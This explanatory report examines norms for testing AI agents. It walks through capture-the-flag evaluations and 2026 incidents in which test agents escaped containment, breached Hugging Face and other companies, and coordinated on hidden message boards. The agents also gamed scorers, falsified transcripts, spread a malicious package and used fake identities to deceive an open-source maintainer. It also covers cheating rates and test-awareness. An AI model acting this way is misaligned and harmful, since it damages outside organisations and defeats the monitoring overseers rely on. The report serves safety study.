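# Who should set the norms for testing AI agents safely and realistically

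## What does testing an AI agent involve, and who does it?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Before releasing an agent, companies and governments run structured tests, called evaluations, to learn whether it could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks. The evaluator, whoever runs the test, usually places the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer or network meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. In 2026 several evaluations still reached real companies and people, and the evaluators responsible began to call for shared norms.

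AI agents are harder to test than chatbots. To test a chatbot, an evaluator asks it a list of questions and grades the answers, and a dangerous answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. An agent takes actions itself. Current systems browse the internet, run the code they write and work with other agents, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Evaluators therefore need to check what an agent does during a task as well as the result, because it can finish the task correctly and still leak a customer's data along the way.

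Testers from nine governments tested agents together in July 2025, in AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. On tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, agents behaved safely in at most 60 to 70% of cases, and reached that rate only for a few combinations of model and risk. In an earlier exercise with conversational tasks, the highest rate was about 99%. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and topics, but the gap is large.

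### One capture-the-flag test from start to finish

Evaluators often measure an agent's hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from human competitions. The agent has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag.

The test starts with a task prompt. In an example that AISI publishes for Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, the prompt is a few lines long. It gives the agent the role of a capture-the-flag player, describes what the flag looks like, and contains instructions to explore the system with the agent's tools and submit what it finds. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, also told their agents the target's network address and that they were carrying out an authorised penetration test (a break-in the owner has agreed to).

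A model by itself only produces text, so an agent also needs a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it in the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. The model may run on its developer's servers throughout, but what the agent can access or change depends on where the harness runs the commands.

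AISI's example uses a Docker container as its sandbox, which is light and quick but shares the core of the host computer's operating system. For stronger isolation, Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave the attacker and the target a full virtual machine each, connected the two by a private network, and restored the attacker's machine to a clean copy after every run. The isolation still failed in one run, when the target machine shut down and the agent continued operating on the host computer. It scanned the local network and began probing other systems until the researchers noticed and stopped it.

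The evaluator also decides how long to let the agent try. AISI's example allows three attempts at an answer and 30 messages. Al-Kaswan and colleagues allowed 60 steps and ran each challenge three times, because the same model can take a different path each time. In the 2025 joint exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word-sized pieces in which models process text) produced almost no extra successes. But a year later, AISI found that raising the limits changed both measured capability and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

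Scoring can be as simple as having a program check whether the flag appears in the agent's answer, but then an agent that gets nine-tenths of the way scores nothing. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore split each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold, and gave credit for each. Their best agent completed 35% of the checkpoints, but a price limit excluded the most expensive models, so the result is little guide to the state of the art. By spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from end to end.

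Then somebody has to read the transcript, which records what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and what they returned. The score alone can mislead. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*. Depending on the set of challenges, only 62 to 87% of the captured flags came with evidence of a break-in. In other cases the flag was in plain view, or the model remembered a published solution, looked one up or guessed. Not all of these were cheats. Of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115. Counting only verified break-ins lowered every model's score by roughly a fifth and changed the ranking.

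Transcripts from the joint exercise also showed that agents ran into bugs in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated what they could do. AISI has since built its software for cyber tests to encourage evaluators to check that a task can be solved.

No team can read every transcript by hand. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had 141,006 runs to search when it looked for problems in its past cyber tests in July 2026. Evaluators therefore use other models to read transcripts, but in the joint exercise two such judge models disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time, and for most languages they erred on the lenient side. These errors affect safety as well as measurement, because evaluators often first learn from the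 transcript that an agent has taken an out-of-scope action, meaning one that nobody had authorised.

Capture-the-flag puzzles are smaller than a real company's network. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that they also lack complexity and barely represent the defenders who would be watching. AISI moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software. In a cyber range, an agent has to carry out many connected steps.

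### What an agent can do and what it will do

All of these are capability tests, which measure what an agent *can* do. Hacking is one of several subjects for such tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the leading developers' industry body, also covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour.

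Success in a capability test is strong evidence that an agent has the capability. An agent that breaks into a machine has shown it can do at least that much, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such results as a lower bound on capability. Failure is much weaker evidence that the agent lacks the capability, since it may have needed a tool it didn't have, run out of tokens or refused. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists the usual methods, including better prompts, extra training on the type of task, more tools, and bypassing the model's safeguards.

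Evaluators remove a model's safeguards to test what it can do. A released model runs behind filters and monitoring that block misuse, so a test with them on would partly measure the filters. A criminal who got around them would have the model's full ability. Anthropic gives essentially this reason for running its capability tests without safeguards, and adds that the practice is safe only with proper containment, meaning all the measures that keep a test's effects inside the test environment.

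"Safeguards off" can mean different things. In the Claude tests that went wrong, Anthropic had removed the filters but left the model's own safety training in place. Evaluators sometimes use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Developers may also test unfinished models, which OpenAI points out in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) may not yet have completed their safety training.

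A behaviour test measures what an agent *will* do when it has the opportunity to misbehave. For example, AISI has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The evaluator wants the model to act as it would in ordinary use, which becomes difficult to achieve once models can recognise that they are being tested.

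In practice, every capability test of an agent also tests its behaviour, whether or not the evaluator planned that. The agent has been told to attack something and has no filters around it, so if the sandbox fails to contain it, outsiders are protected only by the model's own restraint and whatever defences they have.

### The evaluators and their access

Developers run most of their tests themselves because they have the model first and need the results to decide on safeguards. They also hire contractors such as Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environments in which the Claude models acted in unintended ways. Anthropic says that outside partners offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone.

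Non-profit evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research are more independent of the companies. METR also reviews tests run by others, and both Anthropic and AISI asked it for an independent review after their incidents in 2026. The remaining group is government testing institutes, of which AISI is the best documented. Its US counterpart, long known as CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Government institutes can use secret intelligence about threats, which private evaluators seldom see.

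Outside evaluators depend on the developer for nearly everything they need. In *Early lessons*, AISI listed what it needs for a good test: a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, technical discussions with the company's own testers, and time. Its quickest automated checks take one to two weeks including the report, and a thorough examination can take several weeks more, often with a release date approaching. The developer decides how much of this to provide. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2025 through voluntary collaboration, as Whittaker reported in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. The exception is models with openly published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone can download and test.

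This dependence limits what an outside evaluator can demand. If the evaluator sets strict conditions for a test or publishes an embarrassing result, the company may be less willing to give it access next time.

### What a norm would have to settle

Broadly, a norm is any shared expectation about how to test. For agents, a norm could govern at least seven decisions, three of which come before the test begins. The evaluator has to choose how much of the network the agent can reach. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a ready-made set of capture-the-flag challenges, leaves out 22 of the original 100 because they need the internet, while Inspect Evals' *Cybench* offers a sandbox that allows access only to web domains the evaluator picks. AISI's cyber ranges gave agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. The evaluator also has to decide which safeguards to remove and what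 to tell the agent about scope (which systems it may attack and which it must leave alone).

Someone has to monitor the test while it runs, and someone has to be able to stop it. Monitoring can mean a live check that blocks an action or a search through the logs days later. Stopping the test may not be simple. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that switching off the target did not switch off the agent.

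After a test, someone has to decide whether the evaluator publishes what went wrong, in how much detail, and how soon it must notify the people whose systems or accounts the agent touched. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and Anthropic's account both describe such notices, which each organisation sent on its own judgement.

Evaluators have so far made most of these choices privately. At AISI, for instance, senior managers and technical leads choose a sandbox for each evaluation according to its risk. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its incident and changed its approach to internet access, live monitoring and test design before resuming, but other evaluators are not obliged to do the same.

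Whether anyone should set norms for testing AI agents depends partly on what form the norms take. Good practice is advisory, and organisations that ignore it risk only embarrassment. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, of 12 November 2026, is a recent example. It recommends that organisations rehearse emergency shutdowns, give agents short-lived credentials, and avoid relying on prompts alone to keep an agent within its limits. An international network of ten government institutes completed its first guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

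A technical standard turns advice into requirements precise enough for an auditor to check. A standards body usually works out these requirements with industry. A standard is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI hopes that best practice will develop into standards in this way, and says it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

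Contract terms ordinarily bind only the parties who sign them, which would not include a company whose server the agent breaks into. They could still be quite useful between a developer and its contractor. Anthropic traces its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular over whether the test machines had internet access, and a contract can make one side responsible for checking this.

A legal duty applies whether or not the evaluator agrees to it, and a regulator or court can enforce it. Policy has already moved partly in this direction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, alongside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish such a policy. Testing before release is still voluntary in Britain, though in August 2026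 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Choosing among these forms is harder because evaluators do not yet agree on what a good test looks like. Internet access makes a test more realistic but also more dangerous. In its July 2026 report, Anthropic left open how to weigh realism against danger, and called for a broader conversation in the field about how to evaluate increasingly powerful agents "both safely and realistically".

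## What went wrong in the tests of 2026?

In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into outsiders' computer systems during tests, and agents that AISI was testing tried to trick real people into running malicious code. The causes differed. OpenAI's agents broke through their containment, tests hosted by the contractor Irregular had an internet connection left open by mistake, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

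### Containment defeated: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn one specified weakness in a program into a working attack. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products.

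According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began getting past these controls on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service for downloading software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first disclosure that the agents also used four accounts on other services, whose login details they had found exposed online.

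OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on the same internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym test took over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. When the service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board running the next day.

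Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and published an account on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and concerned agents attacking its internal systems. Its staff connected those agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

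Many of the test tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents given more time to work were more likely to join the board. An agent with an impossible task will tend to use all the time it has, so the effects of difficulty and duration are hard to separate.

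OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at the company, unpaid. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

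The agents were trying to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. Most of the agents that joined the attack were trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's first disclosure had described the aim as obtaining the test solutions, but in a sample of 100 agents, that was the main motive for only about 30%, although the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

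Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote this, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because that would be social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it.

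Agents falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the scorer rather than people. Still, these agents were developing ways to make transcripts unreliable as evidence.

The investigation covered only the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, and left out OpenAI's safeguards, its response and the training that had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators had some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

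Agents in training caused trouble elsewhere too. Willison (2026), a software developer, keeps a running list of such incidents, which includes a group of OpenAI agents that spent weeks exchanging messages through public wikis. A norm that covered only evaluations would not have applied to those agents, which were in training, or to the first message board in May.

### Connections left open by mistake

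Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face breach, though some coverage obscured this. OpenAI ran that test itself, on its own research systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) correctly reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, but the OpenAI case was a separate incident. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two further incidents at outside testing partners, one at AISI and one at Irregular. In the Irregular test, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

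Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic started searching its old transcripts on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic reported that in six of the 141,006 runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. The models had been told in their prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had realised that this was false.

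In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to continue its attack. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

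The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was in a real system, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of improvement but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases are too few to establish one.

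Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. By September it had counted four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner, and had found nothing else as severe.

Google had a similar case in May, when its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular. The model stopped each time after determining that the company was real. According to Willison, Google knew about this in July but confirmed it only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked. Google had not thought disclosure necessary, because the model had stopped and had not harmed the companies. Meta disclosed its case in early August. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration"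 by Irregular for giving its model internet access, after which the model exploited a weakness in an outside service.

Irregular admitted that it had provided the access unintentionally and blamed the incidents on human oversight, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. It also said that no model had escaped a sandbox, which seems fair because the connection was already open. Anthropic accepted part of the responsibility, because either company could have checked the connection before the tests or watched the logs during them.

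One contractor, Irregular, was hosting tests for at least four leading developers. A weakness in its procedures can therefore affect most of the industry, but a simple rule, such as checking for an open connection before every test, could also protect several developers at once. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release tests.

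The test of Kimi K3 is harder to classify. Frontier Security, an American start-up, reported in August that the model, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had reached the internet during a test. It found the solution to its task on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and did not break into anything, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the model's behaviour or the test's configuration was at fault. Frontier concluded that if a path to the internet exists, "a sufficiently capable agent will find it". This makes it more likely that the connection was left open than that the model broke through a barrier, but the dispute leaves some doubt.

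### A connection opened on purpose

From 25 to 28 July, AISI compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them with open internet access, for a total of 122 runs. AISI reported that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single agent. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented identities to vouch for the code and emailed the project's maintainers. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. A suspicious member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting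 harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these.

AISI gave several explanations. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution within the rules existed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The faulty prompts do not explain every case, since some agents went out of scope even with workable instructions. It is also unclear whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI later explored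 this question by replaying the incident.

*Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), by the legal-technology group EDRM, classes this case as a failure of authorisation. The agents used a connection that AISI had given them to do things nobody had authorised. They never left their sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. A stronger sandbox would have helped only if it also limited which sites the agents could reach and what they could do there.

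### Weak monitoring and impossible tasks

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, grouped the incidents by cause in much the same way in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said.

He is right about most of them. Anthropic and Irregular noticed nothing for up to three months. At AISI, a general security system picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the trouble began. Staff then ended every run within an hour, so they would probably have stopped the runs sooner if the system had picked up the traffic earlier.

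OpenAI only partly fits Martin's description. Its systems raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and staff investigated both. They linked the first alert to agents using the internal service as a message board, but the people in charge of incident response did not understand what this meant, and the tests continued. OpenAI needed someone who could recognise the danger and had the authority to stop the test, and more alerts would not have helped much.

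Outsiders sometimes caught the agents first. Hugging Face detected the intruders in its systems, and the package registry's automatic checks removed Mythos 5's malware within about an hour. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing, so evaluators cannot count on victims to alert them.

Hard or broken tasks also recur. Besides OpenAI's never-solved tasks and AISI's faulty prompts, two of Anthropic's three original incidents began when Claude could not reach its fictional target. An agent that can finish its task in the intended way has less reason to look for another. Evaluators can fix broken tasks fairly easily, but to find the limit of a model's ability, they have to include some tasks that the model cannot do. Those tasks are the most likely to lead it to look for a workaround.

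### Why the rates cannot be compared

It is tempting to turn these numbers into rates and ask whose agents behaved worst.

| Test | Runs affected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Anthropic's July review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |

The failure rate in AISI's test appears to be about 1,900 times that in Anthropic's, but most of the gap probably comes from how the two organisations counted runs. All of AISI's agents had an open internet connection. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and its account does not give the number with a live connection. If 600 runs had one, for example, Anthropic's rate would be 1%.

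AISI and Anthropic also counted different events. AISI counted any out-of-scope action, including failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems. AISI repeated two difficult challenges, sometimes with a faulty prompt, while Anthropic's review covered a much wider range of tests.

Comparing models within AISI's test is fairer. Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one run in five, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. But the runs were not independent, because some agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. The faulty prompts may also have been spread unevenly across the models.

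The Hugging Face case yields no useful rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board and influenced one another from then on. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, but that figure is little evidence of what any one of them would have done alone.

### Human error or model behaviour?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incidents possible. In these tests, people built agents to find weaknesses in software and then placed them in flawed or permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Machine-learning systems have long found "reward hacks", shortcuts that achieve the stated goal but violate what the designer intended.

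The Irregular cases are the best support for her argument. Anthropic's models were told to attack a target and falsely assured that nothing they could reach was real. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, although it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

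Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thinks the models are a large part of the problem. Agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised, which suggests to him a persistent trait rather than a quirk of one company's training. He points out that AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of it but have not managed to. He adds that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

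The Hugging Face case is his strongest evidence. Each agent had instructions to use only one specified weakness, and many acknowledged in writing that the attack was out of scope before joining it. A badly designed test can explain why they looked for another route, but not why they took one they had just described as off limits. Opus 4.7's persistence against a company it had recognised as real supports the same conclusion.

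Although training has not removed this behaviour, it varied a good deal with the model and the setup it ran in. Gemini stopped when it recognised a real target, as did Anthropic's research model. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions of its public products.

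OpenAI's review of its training records found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for answers they had copied, or for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that both habits became more common as training went on. If the review is correct, Hobbhahn is right that the models had acquired a real disposition to go out of bounds, and Mitchell is also right to look for the human decisions behind it.

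The Hugging Face case suggests that norms for testing would need to cover both careless set-up and agents that recognise the limits of a test and go past them anyway. Evaluators can deal with careless set-up by checking their networks and prompts. An outside evaluator can also contain an agent that knowingly goes past the limits, but only the developer can change how it was trained.

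## Why do testers want realistic conditions?

The simplest norm would forbid live connections in dangerous tests, since an agent with no connection to the outside world cannot attack anyone outside the test. Many evaluators resist such a ban because they want realistic conditions, for two reasons. First, an agent that lacks the tools, internet access and time of a real attacker may look less dangerous than it is. Second, a model that recognises a test may act differently from how it would in ordinary use. A live connection sometimes helps when testing capability, but tests of behaviour mostly need a convincing simulation.

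### What a real attacker would have

Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, argues that to measure a model's capabilities, evaluators have to get it "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports his view alongside those of other security specialists debating whether to give test sandboxes controlled internet access. Doing so would reverse a generation of practice, in which analysts have isolated sandboxes to keep malware from doing damage elsewhere.

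Lahav has an interest in the outcome, because the connections his company left open by mistake would look less like a lapse if internet access became normal. But AISI, which has no tests to sell, gave much the same reason for giving its own agents internet access. It said it wanted to mirror the tools an attacker would have.

The best evidence on how such conditions change scores is about time, which for an agent mostly means the number of tokens it may use. AISI has found that larger budgets raise scores. According to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI tested. That is 20 times the higher limit in the 2025 joint exercise, so an evaluator who kept the old limit would have seriously underestimated the newer model. Testers can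 give an agent more time without connecting it to the internet.

Unrealistic conditions can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. The cyber ranges in the Mythos Preview test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so success there did not show that the model could break into a well-defended network. AISI concluded that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. It has since built harder ones, but Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

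The effect of internet access is much less clear. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same agents on the same tasks with and without it. AISI's July runs don't allow this comparison because every agent had an open connection. Access probably helps, because an agent can download tools and read about newly discovered weaknesses, but evaluators who opened a connection accepted a known kind of risk without knowing how much the connection would help.

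### High scores from cheating

Internet access can also raise an agent's score by letting it cheat. On 21 July 2026, four days before it began the runs that went wrong, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its cyber tests. The study defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a route the task was not meant to allow. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

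AISI had an AI monitor read each run, including the model's reasoning, and checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, although no prompt had encouraged it. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI suspects that the details of each model's training matter more than its capability.

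Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The internet searches complicate the capability argument. An agent that looks up a known weakness is showing a useful skill, since a criminal would do the same, but a criminal attacking a real company could not look up a published solution to that particular break-in. An evaluator who allows searches has to work out which of these the agent looked up in each run.

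Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often called it permitted. Their written reasoning frequently did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, which takes time. To the best of their knowledge, no cheating has inflated a published score, but they cannot rule out cheating that nobody noticed. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a research post by Hamin and Edelman for the US institute CAISI, addresses the same problem.

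In one of AISI's cases, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and a model wrote code, ran it on an outside service on the open internet, and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI responded by strengthening its own systems, which did not protect outsiders. The case resembled what happened soon afterwards in the July runs, where agents again had open internet access and, in some cases, prompts that ruled out the intended solution.

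### Models that suspect a test

AISI calls testing behaviour "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring capability. Much of the difficulty comes from evaluation awareness, a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

In 2025 AISI placed three Anthropic models in simulated scenarios to see whether they would misbehave, for example by sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 could both tell test scenarios from real use when asked, so their good behaviour was weaker evidence of how they would behave outside tests. Sonnet 4.5 also suggested unprompted that it might be in a test more often than Opus 4.5 did.

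Later models have also suspected that they were being tested. In about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An agent may also find clues in its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

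Such suspicion can distort a test's results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it thinks are real and 1% of the runs it thinks are tests. If it suspects a test in half of its runs, the evaluator will observe misbehaviour in 5.5% of them (half of 10% plus half of 1%). If a later version suspects a test in 90% of its runs, the observed rate falls to 1.9%, even though that version is just as likely to misbehave when it believes a run is real.

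Better training could also produce the 1.9% rate. A model that still suspected that half of its runs were tests would misbehave in 1.9% of all runs if its rate in the runs it thought were real had fallen from 10% to 2.8%. The evaluator cannot tell from the observed rate which of the two changes occurred.

A test can understate the danger if the model holds back because it thinks someone is checking its conduct. It can also overstate the danger, because a model may see no harm in attacking targets it thinks are simulated. AISI had to deal with both possibilities when it investigated its own incident.

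### AISI's replays

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project, to find out whether the model had understood that its targets were real.

A model can hold only a limited amount of text, so on a long task it periodically replaces its history with a summary. The AISI team took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to the project's maintainer. They first replaced words such as "persona", which had wrongly described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people.

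From there the model either resumed its task or answered direct questions about the maintainer. A simulator without internet access generated a fake result for each command, so the model could not harm anyone. The team ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. The team then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with an instruction to undo what the model had already done. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

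Telling the model that its target was real made no measurable difference, while prohibiting the attacks stopped most of them. The replays were a severe test in that they began partway through an attack, after Mythos 5 had created an account and posted a malicious request, and its summary still listed the next steps. The same clarifications might have worked better at the start. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but that once an attack had begun the model almost never stopped.

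Mythos 5 was the most persistent model, but others showed the same inconsistency. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in conditions where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

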